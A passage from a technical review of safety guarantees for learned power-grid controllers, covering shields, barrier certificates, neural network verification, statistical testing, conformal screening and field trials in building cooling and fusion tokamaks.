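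This version of the guarantee holds only if the maximum disturbance shrinks to zero as the system approaches its resting point. That condition suits modeling errors, which matter less near that point, but a generator can trip even when the grid is calm. Donti and colleagues derive other versions, including one for H-infinity control, a classical method for handling outside disturbances. The set of safe actions also does not account for equipment limits. If the device in the example could deliver no more than 1.5, it would have no safe action when x is 1.

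### Shields

Projection needs a Lyapunov function, which is hard to find for a grid whose equations change with every switching action. A shield needs only a simulator. Gitesh Malik describes one for topology control in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, published in April 2026. At each step:

1. The policy proposes an action, which is either to disconnect one line or to do nothing.
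2. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead with that action.
3. If every line stays at or below 98 percent of its limit, the controller carries out the action.
4. Otherwise it does nothing.

The paper's general description has the shield look for the closest safe action instead, but its implementation notes give this simpler rule.

The last step is weak because there is no check that taking no action is safe. Malik tested the controllers on the 14-substation grid with a line forced out of service, in episodes of up to 200 steps.

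| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50 | 121% | – |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival, a large improvement for such a simple check. Malik calls safety here a "runtime invariant", a condition that always holds, but the peak of 114 percent is well above the limit. The outage may have overloaded a line, in which case the shield could only block actions that would make the overload worse.

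In the two-level version, a higher policy chooses a goal for the grid's layout. The shield blocked only one action every four episodes, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy. The outage results don't include a test of the two-level policy without a shield, which would have shown whether it did.

On the large grid, the plain policy survived all 200 steps without a shield and peaked at 88 percent, against 87 percent for the full design, so the test was evidently too easy to tell them apart. On the small grid without outages, adding the shield to the plain policy raised its reward by about a third. Malik doesn't compare any of these controllers with one that never acts, which would be a strong competitor when the only possible action is to disconnect a line.

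A one-step check can also approve an action that leads to an overload no later action can prevent. Suppose a line is loaded to 90 percent of its limit, and the proposed switch would raise that by 8 points every five minutes. Redispatching a generator can offset 3 points of the rise in each five-minute step after the first. The shield approves the switch because the line will be at 98 percent after five minutes, but after ten minutes it will be at 103 percent even with full redispatch.

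A predictive safety filter looks further ahead and accepts an action only if a backup controller could still bring the system to a state where it can be kept safe indefinitely. In the example, the filter would simulate the switch followed by full redispatch, find the 103 percent and reject the switch. As long as the model is right and no unforeseen event occurs, each accepted action leaves a working backup plan, so the controller always has a safe option. It requires more simulation at every step and a backup controller that engineers have to design and verify.

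The Simplex architecture, which predates deep learning, switches from a better-performing but unverified controller to a simple verified one when the system nears the edge of the region from which it can recover. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, write that engineers usually have to define this region very conservatively, so the better controller is used less often than it could be. Later versions enlarge the region by calculating which states the system can reach.

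Their own design is for systems with random disturbances. A "safety advisor" computes the action most likely to meet a written requirement. A supervisor checks the history so far and the untrusted controller's proposed action, and substitutes the advisor's action if the proposed one breaks the supervisor's rules. The guarantee is probabilistic and holds however the controller was trained.

The advisor is hard to scale because it works on a simplified system with a finite number of states, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each of 59 line loadings into only ten levels would give 10^59 combinations. Zhong and colleagues reduce the problem by designing the advisor on a smaller model of the system, which helps only if the smaller model is accurate enough.

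### When no safe action exists

A system can be within every limit and still be unable to avoid a violation. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two cars that haven't yet collided but are closing too fast to brake in time. A controller can prevent such violations only by treating these states as unsafe in advance, so the paper's safety index combines the distance to an obstacle with the speed of approach. A similar index for a power line might add its percentage loading to twice its rise per step, so that a line at 94 percent and rising by 4 points per step would already score 102.

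A good index keeps the controller from steering the grid into a hopeless state, but a storm can still put the grid there. A shield for a real grid therefore needs a last resort that it can always carry out, usually cutting off some demand.

Disconnecting customers is a last resort for restoring voltage, and the standard automatic scheme often disconnects far more of them than necessary. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) propose two safe RL methods for choosing how much demand to cut, and demonstrate them in simulations of a 39-bus grid.

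A wrong model is harder to deal with because the shield gives no sign of it. If the simulator underestimates a line's loading by 3 percentage points, a shield with a threshold of 98 percent will approve actions that take the line to 101 percent. Su and colleagues warn more generally that constraints that hold in theory may fail in deployment because simulation models differ from real systems. Malik's tests don't show how the shield performs with a wrong model, because its forecast came from the same simulator that ran the grid.

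Lowering the threshold to 95 percent would allow for the error but would also block some useful actions. A better shield for a transmission grid would also run the N-1 check on each proposed action, so that it accounts for the uncertainty set.

Neither change helps against false measurements. Unless the shield has its own sensors, its simulation starts from the wrong state because it uses the same false data that mislead the policy.

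### Learning the certificate together with the policy

A barrier certificate marks out a region that the system can never leave. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, use a function B that is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. Under the controller, it must satisfy

rate of change of B ≤ λB

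for some constant λ. When B reaches zero, the right-hand side is zero, so B can't rise any further and the system never enters the unsafe states. A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles. A barrier certificate shows that it stays within its limits, which is usually what a grid operator wants to know.

Wang and colleagues report that searching for a certificate after training a policy often fails, even after many attempts, and a failed search gives little information to guide the next round of training. Their method measures how far the best candidate certificate falls short of the required conditions, then changes the policy to reduce the shortfall. When the shortfall reaches zero, the candidate is a valid certificate. The method found one in most of their experiments, which covered a range of linear and nonlinear systems.

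The certificate applies to equations estimated from data, so an error in those equations can invalidate it. The search for a certificate is also hard to scale up. One version uses a square matrix with (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 rows for a system with n variables, if the conditions contain terms up to the fourth power. The matrix has only 10 rows for three variables, but a 39-bus grid with an angle and a frequency at each bus has 78 variables and needs 3,160 rows, or about 5 million separate entries. Wang and colleagues offer a second version that scales better.

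Ma and colleagues learn the safety index and the policy together from experience, without equations. In a set of simulated robot tasks, their method was the only one with no violations in any environment, while standard constrained RL algorithms always had some. It earned somewhat less reward than the others in goal-reaching tasks and about as much in object-pushing tasks. But they verify the index numerically, on states the robot visited, which is strong test evidence but not a proof.

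A paper with "barrier" in its title therefore doesn't necessarily offer a guarantee. Su and colleagues list projection, Lyapunov methods, shields and safety layers among the methods that can guarantee hard limits, and barrier functions among those that only encourage a policy to respect them. That classification is fair when the barrier is a term in the training objective, as it often is in power-system studies, but not when it is a barrier certificate that a solver has verified.

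### Whether learning adds anything to the guarantee

A sceptical engineer could object that in every design with a proof, the guarantee comes from the model, not from learning. The proof for frequency control would also hold for random slopes, as long as none were negative. A shield gives the grid the same protection whether the policy is trained or random.

The main attraction of these controllers is that their guarantee does not depend on what the neural network learns. An assessor can check a short argument about increasing curves, or a shield of a few hundred lines of code, without understanding the network. Developers can retrain the network as often as they like without redoing the proof. Learning affects only performance, so a mistake in it costs money rather than causing a blackout.

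The designs also differ greatly in how much they depend on their models. A shield needs accurate values for every line, whereas the frequency proof relies only on the general form of the equations and holds even if the values for inertia or line strength are wrong. Restricting the shape of the controller's response seems safer where the physics allows it, though this protects against instability and not against overheated lines.

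The objection is stronger for performance. Cui and colleagues train their controllers by passing gradients through the known equations of the grid, which is closer to ordinary optimisation than to trial and error. A standard RL algorithm with the same network took nearly four times as long and produced a result about 5 percent worse. The gains of 11 to 30 percent in frequency and voltage control are also measured against a straight-line controller. An engineer could draw an increasing curve with four or five segments, tune it with a conventional optimiser and have the same guarantee. Comparing the learned controllers with such a curve would show how much of the gain requires a neural network.

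## Verifying a trained policy by proof or by statistics

Most learned grid policies have no guarantee built into their structure, so engineers have to check them after training. A proof covers every input in a stated range, but it requires a system that can be written as equations. Engineers can use a statistical test on anything they can run, including real equipment, though it covers only a sample of cases.

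### Bounding a network's output over a box of inputs

Suppose a small neural network decides how many megawatts a battery discharges. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, measure how far the loading of two lines is from normal, on a scale from −1 to 1. The possible inputs fill a square, or a box if there are more than two of them. The network has two neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

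and its output is h₁ + h₂. An engineer wants a proof that the battery never discharges at more than 2.5 megawatts. Testing a million points in the square would not provide one, because the inputs between those points would remain unchecked.

The fastest method computes a range for each neuron. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. h₂ has the same range, so the output is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because the two neurons can't both reach 2 at once. h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1.

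A tighter method replaces each neuron with a straight line that is never below it. For any z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2,

so x₂ cancels out and the output is at most 3. That still doesn't prove the limit.

The verifier can then split the problem into cases. Each neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. The battery's discharge is 2x₁ if both neurons are on, x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ if only one is on, and zero if both are off. None of these can exceed 2 megawatts, which proves the limit.

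Two neurons give four cases, and n neurons can give 2^n. Specialised verifiers such as α,β-CROWN start with straight-line bounds, adjust the slopes to tighten them, and split neurons into cases only where the result is still unclear. With enough time, this method always reaches an answer. But *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that the problem is NP-hard, and the time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

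A grid also has hundreds or thousands of limits to check. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) shows how to check them all at once. If a and b are the margins to two limits, the smaller margin equals a − max(0, a − b), and a ReLU neuron can compute the max term. A few extra layers can therefore reduce all the margins to the smallest one, and the verifier only has to prove that this one stays positive.

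Even a proof about a fixed network depends on the computer's arithmetic. The organisers of VNN-COMP, a competition for verification tools, reported in 2025 that some inputs caused a network to violate a requirement on one machine's hardware but not on another's. An operator would need to prove each limit with a small margin to allow for such differences.

### Why a closed loop is harder

In operation, each decision changes the grid and therefore the next input. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy that withstands errors at each individual step can still become unsafe as those errors build up. Reachability analysis is meant to account for this buildup. It starts from a box of possible states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the calculation from that set.

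Each set has to be slightly too large, and the excess compounds. Suppose a voltage is within 1 percent of its target and the policy always corrects half of the error, so the true error halves at every step. A crude verifier that bounds the error and the correction separately gets ±1 percent for the error and ±0.5 percent for the correction, which add up to a range of ±1.5 percent for the next error. After ten steps its range is about ±58 percent, when the true error is at most 0.001 percent.

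Better tools track how the correction depends on the error, which solves this simple case. With a real network, the computed range is still somewhat too wide. If each step makes the range just 5 percent too wide, the excess compounds, and after a day of five-minute decisions the range will be more than a million times too wide.

The physics of an AC grid makes the bounds even looser. Power is the product of voltage and current, and straight lines fit a product poorly. If the voltage lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the current between 0 and 2, the standard straight-line bounds can be off by 0.1 in either direction. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) also had to replace the formula for the size of a voltage or current, √(a² + b²), with simpler ones that can be about 8 percent too high or too low.

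Some lines also amplify errors. Giraud and colleagues describe a line with very little reactance, on which a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50, in the units grid engineers use. Simulators such as Grid2Op find the flows by repeating a calculation until it converges, which standard bounding methods can't handle because there is no fixed formula to bound.

Topology control is probably the hardest case to verify. The policy may pick different switches for different inputs in the same box, and each switch gives the grid a different set of equations. If three actions are possible at each step, an hour of five-minute decisions has 3^12, or about 531,000, sequences for the verifier to follow.

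Outages are random too, so the chance of failure is rarely zero and a proof that the grid never fails may not exist. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) instead prove an upper limit on the probability of failure in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. They look for a function that is at most 1 in every starting state, at least λ in every unsafe state, and falls on average at each step until the system reaches its goal. If they find one, the system has at most a 1/λ chance of ever becoming unsafe, just as a gambler who starts with one coin and plays at unfavourable odds has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding 100 coins.

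This method is a probabilistic version of a Lyapunov proof, and its guarantee has no time limit. But it requires known equations, a known distribution of disturbances, and a policy and system without sudden jumps, which excludes line switching. Žikelić and colleagues tested it on a small navigation task with nine rooms.

### The largest grid networks verified so far

Research on power systems has mostly verified neural networks that make a single decision. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believe was the first such framework in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. Their networks classify grid states as safe or unsafe, and their largest test grid had 162 buses. Later studies verified networks that approximate the cheapest dispatch for a given demand, which they can do thousands of times faster than an optimiser.

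Chevalier and colleagues verified a neural network with 10 layers and 1,000 neurons on a 300-bus grid, where every load could vary by 25 percent either way. After the researchers raised the generator limits by 20 percent, the verifier took 18 seconds to prove that no generator would exceed them. Gurobi, a general-purpose optimiser, had not finished after an hour. At the real limits, the verifier found a violation in less than six seconds. Their N-1 check, which matters more to operators, used a four-bus grid and a network with four neurons.

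Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, looked for the most that a neural network's dispatch could cost above the best dispatch, including penalties for overloaded lines. On a 300-bus grid where total demand could vary by 5 percent and each load could also vary slightly, finding the exact answer took almost three hours. On a 1,354-bus grid, no case finished within six hours. For the widest range of demand on that larger grid, a search found an excess cost of about $579,000, but the proof could only rule out an excess above $236 million.

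The 300-bus case also shows why a proof can justify its longer running time. A gradient-based attack took under a minute to find an excess cost of $572,000, but the true worst case was $651,000. An engineer relying on the attack would have underestimated the worst case by 12 percent.

Both studies use the DC model, a linear approximation that ignores voltage. Giraud and colleagues use the full AC equations on grids of up to 793 buses, with neural networks of three hidden layers and up to 250 neurons per layer. They describe this as the first complete verification of all operating limits for large networks of this type. "Verification" here means proving an upper bound on the violations, and that bound can be far above zero. The table shows the largest voltage violations on the 793-bus grid, as a fraction of the intended voltage.

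| Training | Worst case in 5,000 tests | Proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 53 |
| With a penalty on the ceiling | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A violation of 53 times the intended voltage is unrealistic, and the figure mainly reflects loose bounds. Adding the ceiling to the training objective cut it by a factor of about 150, to 0.35, which is still far too high for an operator to rely on. The ordinary network nevertheless did better in tests. The best result was on the 57-bus grid, where the penalised network provably never overloads a line at any demand between 60 and 100 percent of nominal.

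*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) argues against using such proofs to decide which networks to adopt, because they take a lot of computation and worst cases are often orders of magnitude worse than average performance. This objection is reasonable when the worst case is an hour of high costs, but much weaker for line and voltage limits, where one violation can start a blackout.

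None of these networks is an RL policy. Marzari and colleagues compare verification tools on RL policies, but for aircraft control, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft, and the tools check only single decisions. They report that closed-loop verification doesn't yet have standard benchmarks. Chevalier and colleagues cite two earlier studies on RL in distribution grids. Both work out a region of feasible decisions, and the second also moves any decision outside that region into it. That is closer to shielding the policy than to verifying it.

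One kind of tool in the survey maps the region where a policy picks unsafe actions, instead of only reporting whether such a region exists. This could be useful for grids well before a full proof is possible. For the spacecraft policy, the PREMAP tool mapped about 75 percent of the unsafe region in 85 seconds. Designers could use such a map to decide where the policy needs more training or when a backup should take over. They couldn't treat everything outside the map as safe, because it leaves out about a quarter of the unsafe region.

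### Proving that false readings cannot change a decision

Checking single decisions is useful against false measurements because it can prove that errors up to a given size would not change the decision. Suppose a policy rates waiting at 80 points and switching a line at 74, and takes the higher-rated action. A verifier proves that if every reading is wrong by at most 1 percentage point, waiting still rates at least 77 and switching at most 76, so no false readings within that limit can change the decision. For errors of up to 2 percentage points, the two ranges might overlap. The proof would then fail, although the decision might still be the same.

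If the proof succeeds at every step of a simulated week, false readings can't change the first action, so the grid reaches the same second state as it would with true readings. The same holds at every later step, so the 2,016 separate proofs together cover every possible sequence of false readings within the limit. The looseness doesn't compound as it does in reachability analysis.

This argument works only for policies that choose from a list of actions and don't use earlier readings. If a policy sets a battery's output on a continuous scale, a false reading can always shift the output a little. The argument also covers only the demand and outages of that week. It will usually fail at some steps, because a policy that sometimes switches and sometimes waits may pass through states where the two actions are nearly tied. The verifier must then follow both actions, so the number of branches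 grows again.

Randomised smoothing does not require bounding the network. The controller makes many copies of the readings, adds random noise to each, and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the policy chooses the same action for 97.7 percent of noisy copies, no combined error smaller than 2 points can change the controller's action. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the readings. The controller estimates the percentage from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. If an attacker spreads the error evenly over 59 line readings, the guarantee covers only 0.26 points on each. The perturbation agents that Tjhay and colleagues used in their tests could change readings by 10 percent.

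A certificate of this kind also doesn't show that the decision is good, since a policy that always waits would pass however large the errors were.

### What a clean test record shows

Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues report no violations in 500 simulated attacks on their battery policy. If a policy fails with probability p and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 500 is

(1 − p)^500.

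This equals 5 percent when p is about 0.6 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the tests therefore show only that the failure rate is below 0.6 percent. If one such scenario occurs every day, that still allows about two failures a year.

After a large number of tests n without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is roughly 3/n. A controller that decides every five minutes makes about 1.05 million decisions in ten years. Showing with 95% confidence that it would fail less than once in that time takes three times as many decisions without a failure, or about 3.15 million. That is 30 years of operation on a real grid. If the controller fails once during testing, the requirement rises to about 47 years.

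A simulator can simulate 30 years much faster, but then the assumption of independence becomes a problem. If it replays one recorded year of demand and weather 30 times, with different random outages each time, the test covers 30 years of outages but only one year of weather. For failures that depend on the weather alone, a test with no failures rules out only rates above three a year.

The calculation also assumes that the grid and the policy stay the same. But grids gain solar panels and lose old power stations, and retraining a policy restarts the count, so a policy retrained every year can never build up 30 years of operation on a real grid.

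Žikelić and colleagues point out that a failure must also show up within a run of limited length for testing to detect it. For example, a water network whose tanks drain over five days would pass any number of one-day tests.

This calculation does not hold against an intelligent attacker, because the failure rate describes conditions drawn at random and an attacker chooses them. A policy that fails in one scenario out of 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of passing 500 random tests, but an attacker who finds that scenario can use it every time. The risk then depends on how hard the scenario is to find, and random tests provide little evidence about that.

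### Simulating rare failures

Ordinary simulation uses most of its computing time on days when nothing goes wrong, so rare-event simulation focuses on dangerous days and then corrects the results for the resulting bias.

Importance sampling makes failures more likely in the simulator. Suppose a grid blacks out only if two particular lines trip on the same day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. A blackout then has a 1 in a million chance each day, and estimating that figure to within about 10 percent would take 100 million simulated days. If engineers raise both trip probabilities to 10 percent, the two lines trip together on 1 percent of the simulated days. Each of these blackouts counts for only

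(0.001/0.1)² = 1/10,000

of a blackout, so the estimate is still 1 percent × 1/10,000, or one in a million. This version needs only about 10,000 simulated days for the same accuracy.

This method needs fewer runs only if engineers know which two lines matter. If they raised the trip probability to 10 percent for all 59 lines of a test grid, about six would be out on a typical simulated day. Most of the resulting blackouts would be ones that almost never occur in practice, and the estimate would depend on a handful of runs with very large weights. Failures unrelated to line trips, such as a jammed breaker, would not be simulated any more often.

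Splitting breaks the path to a blackout into stages. Suppose a line becomes overloaded on one day in 100, one overload in 100 leads to a second overload, and one second overload in 100 leads to a blackout. Engineers simulate 10,000 days, save the states in which the first overload occurred, and start another 10,000 runs from those states. They then start 10,000 more from the states in which a second overload occurred and multiply the three rates, which again gives one in a million. The 30,000 runs give an error of about 17 percent.

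Splitting suits cascading failures because they tend to grow step by step. It helps less when a single bad decision causes the blackout, because there are no intermediate stages to save. Marzari and colleagues still list the probability of rare events over long periods among the open problems of RL verification.

Like ordinary simulation, both techniques give the policy's failure rate in the simulator. If lines trip independently in the simulator but a real storm brings down several together, the true rate could be hundreds of times higher.

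### Conformal screening

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around a forecast, and it works for any forecasting method, including a neural network. Suppose engineers have 999 past cases in which a simulator predicted the highest voltage on a distribution grid and meters recorded the actual value. They calculate how far each prediction was below the actual value and sort these errors. If the tenth largest is 0.015, they add 0.015 to every new prediction. The chance that the next voltage is above the adjusted prediction is at most 1 percent.

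Before anyone sees the data, the new error is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so it has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among the ten largest. This proof doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed or how good the simulator is, although a bad simulator leads to a large margin.

Before carrying out a policy's action, the controller adds this margin to the predicted voltage. With a limit of 1.05, it accepts an action with a predicted voltage of 1.03, because the adjusted voltage is 1.045. If the predicted voltage is 1.04, the adjusted voltage is 1.055, so the controller rejects the action or passes it on for a fuller check.

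The 1 percent is an average over all cases, so if only 2 percent of proposed actions are dangerous, the screen could accept half of the dangerous ones and still meet the guarantee. Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis (2026), in *Trustworthiness Layer for Foundation Models in Power Systems*, use a stratified version with separate margins for different groups of cases. They apply it to a general-purpose grid model that screens for N-k security, aiming to minimise the number of dangerous cases it misses. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) does something similar for N-1 security. A fast linear model helps to identify line losses that don't need a full calculation, and an audited statistical certificate replaces the usual fixed rule for skipping them.

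The proof requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. A learned policy can easily break this condition. If the 999 cases come from when human operators ran the grid, the policy may steer the grid into states where the simulator's errors are larger than in those cases.

Several methods relax the condition. If engineers know how much more common each type of case has become, they can weight the old data accordingly. Another method raises or lowers the margin as new results come in, so that the long-run miss rate meets its target however conditions change. A long-run rate offers limited reassurance for a grid, because the misses could all come during a storm, before the margin has adjusted.

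*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* builds the change into the margin from the start, using an uncertainty set like those in robust RL. The set allows every error to grow by a small amount and a small share of cases to change completely. To allow for errors growing by 0.005 and half a percent of cases becoming arbitrarily bad, engineers would take the fifth-largest past error instead of the tenth and add 0.005, apart from a small correction for sampling error. If they allow more than 1 percent of cases to become arbitrarily bad, no finite margin can guarantee a 1 percent miss rate.

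*Safety Screening for Voltage Control in Active Distribution Grids via Distributionally Robust Conformal Screening* (Ellinas et al., 2026) combines historical data with a simulator. This makes sense for a new policy because historical data contain real errors but don't show how the grid responds to that policy. A simulator can generate those responses, but its output doesn't show where the simulator itself is wrong.

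### A network, a model or a plant

The word "verified" can refer to very different things, and a policy that passes one kind of check may never have faced another.

| Method | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network verification | One decision, for every input in a box | What the grid does next |
| Reachability analysis or a certificate | Every run of the closed loop in a model | Whether the model is accurate |
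| Simulator tests, including rare-event simulation | The failure rate in a model | Whether the model is accurate, and intelligent attackers |
| Conformal screening with real data | The average miss rate on the plant | Changed conditions, and which cases it misses |
| Operation of the real plant | The plant's failure rate during the trial | Rare failures, later changes and intelligent attackers |

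A proof can be combined with a statistical margin. Suppose a proof shows that every line in the model stays below 96 percent of its limit, and a conformal margin shows that the model underestimates the highest loading by less than 3 percentage points in 99 percent of cases. The real lines then stay below 99 percent of their limits in at least 99 percent of cases, provided conditions haven't changed.

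However, the guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 1 percent, which is about three of the 288 decisions made each day. Reducing this to one decision every ten years would take at least 1.05 million recorded cases, or ten years of data. Even then, the margin would have to be as large as the worst error on record.

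## Evidence from real equipment and a real blackout

Learned controllers have run on real energy equipment since at least 2019, though seldom where a failure would cut off the public's supply. Su and colleagues summarise the publicly reported cases in power systems, which cover gas turbines, coal plants and cooling systems. No learned policy in these cases switches lines, controls voltage across a network or dispatches generators on a live grid. Su and colleagues conclude that the technology has reached "low-risk, small-scale systems", although that description fits large coal plants poorly.

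### Power stations and cooling plants

The 2019 case is a gas turbine tuner that Siemens Energy developed with DEWA, Dubai's electricity and water utility. It runs on four turbines and combines RL with a digital twin (a simulation matched to a particular machine) to adjust inlet temperature and reduce emissions. Su and colleagues also mention about 25 percent fewer outages, but this is a forecast that depends on later upgrades.

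DeepThermal, which ran at four large coal plants in China, learned entirely from one to two years of operating records. In experiments lasting 60 to 90 minutes, it raised combustion efficiency by up to 0.52 percent. Its training penalised violations of limits with an adjustable weight, an approach that failed to keep policies within their limits in RL2Grid. The experiments may have been long enough to measure a fuel saving, but they were far too short to show how often the policy would break a limit.

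The best-documented trials are in the cooling of buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month tests of a policy from Google and DeepMind at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the policy chose 12 settings for the plant that chills the buildings' water.

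The policy issued commands directly, but the building's management system checked each one and could change it. Conventional controllers then worked to reach the chosen settings. When no available action was safe, the policy returned control to the building's usual rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the policy and the building's usual rule-based controller. They discarded the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The policy used 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the mixed-use building. It stayed within the comfort and equipment limits about as often as the rule-based controller. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the test, so it was a stronger baseline than the controllers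 in most buildings.

The savings were smallest in hot weather and under heavy load. Luo and colleagues suggest that there is little to optimise when equipment is running near its maximum. A mistake would also matter most in those hours, so the average saving is a poor guide to how useful the policy is under stress.

The policy did not train against an adversary, or even in a simulator. It learned from the buildings' own data, and its caution came from a group of neural networks that all predicted the result of each action. It rejected an action unless

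average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit.

Suppose the limit on water temperature is 7.5 degrees and α is 1. If the networks predict 7.2 degrees on average with a spread of 0.4, the policy rejects the action, because 7.6 is over the limit. This guards against errors that make the networks' predictions differ, but not against errors they all share. Shared errors were a realistic danger here because the old controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict its results well without using those settings. Luo and colleagues found this problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

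The real buildings also had disturbances that few simulator trials include. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Heat exchangers slowly clogged and recovered after cleaning. The software that passed on the policy's commands changed several times during the trial. Luo and colleagues coped partly by retraining every day, so the measured savings came from a series of policies, none of which ran long enough to build up a safety record.

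Sources disagree on whether Google's earlier data-centre cooling system counts as RL. Su and colleagues include it, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it without a public primary source showing that the controller used RL rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues' own algorithm predicts the results of many candidate actions and picks the best. They describe it as similar to the one in the data centres, so both systems may be near the boundary between RL and predictive control.

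Other cooling results are harder to judge. The telecommunications company TELUS cut annual electricity use by nearly 12 percent in pilots at small data centres. A commercial building in northern Europe reportedly cut its heating and cooling bill by 54 percent, but Su and colleagues describe no alternating test like the one above, so other changes may explain part of the drop. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds more generally that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

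### Fusion experiments

Fusion research provides the clearest cases of direct control. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma with magnetic fields. The plasma can escape control within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to approve each command.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, tested policies on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. A conventional controller forms the plasma, and after about 0.09 seconds the policy takes over all 19 control coils and sends commands 10,000 times a second. In the basic test, the plasma's edge was typically within 0.75 centimetres of its target, and the goal was 2 centimetres. The policies were trained in a simulator and ran on the machine without further adjustment.

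During training, the simulator varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and current profile over ranges drawn from earlier experiments, and included delays and sensor noise. Like ordinary RL, this randomised training gives rare failures little weight.

In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested policies outside their training range on DIII-D, an American tokamak. Each policy took over partway through a discharge (a single run of the machine) so that a failure would not spoil other scientists' work. They tested one policy, trained mainly on weakly heated plasma, under 7.5 megawatts of continuous heating. It kept control, but the plasma strayed further from its target until the heating stopped.

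Policies from a second training method coped much better with changes in heating. One of them usually kept the average error in the plasma's shape below 1.2 centimetres. The vertical position of an important boundary point was still off by about 4 centimetres, which Subbotin and colleagues attribute to differences between the simulator and the machine. They suggest that a fusion power plant should treat any state outside the training range as a failure and activate its protection systems. A grid operator could do the same for conditions outside the uncertainty set, provided that the protection system still works in states the policy can't handle.

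The most recent trial used the least varied training. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a simulation of one past discharge, then used it in more than ten real ones. The policy controlled only the plasma's height, and only during a set window before the usual controller took over again. In seven discharges they chose as representative, the average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the usual controller's, and the policy drove its coil less hard.

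In simulations of a discharge that the policy had not trained on, its time-weighted tracking error was about twice that of the conventional controller. Adding a correction for accumulated error, as some of the learned frequency controllers do, reduced the policy's error to less than half the conventional controller's. This correction is standard in classical control, and it made up for much of the mismatch between the training discharge and the new one without any adversarial training.

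*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) explicitly aimed for robustness. It used RL to plan a safe plasma shutdown, with many parallel simulations to allow for uncertain starting conditions and plasma behaviour. One experiment raised the plasma current by 20 percent, to a level at which TCV had no shutdown data. At the original current, retraining between days of experiments also made shutdowns faster and less disruptive. But RL planned the path in advance and did not adjust it in response to measurements during the shutdown.

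Tokamaks are becoming a regular testing ground for RL. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, October 2026) lists five where RL has been used for magnetic control. These machines can tolerate failures that a grid can't. In one recent series on EXL-50U, 95 of 251 discharges ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Disruptions can damage the machine, but they don't cut off anyone's electricity. The trials are also short. A three-second run on DIII-D counted as long, so even hundreds of successful discharges would add up to only minutes of operation.

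### What grid operators use

A grid operator said to "use AI" may be using it for forecasting, planning, advice or closed-loop control. Only closed-loop control sends a policy's output to the equipment without a person's approval.

Forecasting software predicts demand or solar output, but people or other programs decide how to respond. An accurate forecast is therefore little evidence that a learned controller would make good decisions. For example, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds that data-centre researchers rarely connect the accuracy of their predictions with the energy saved.

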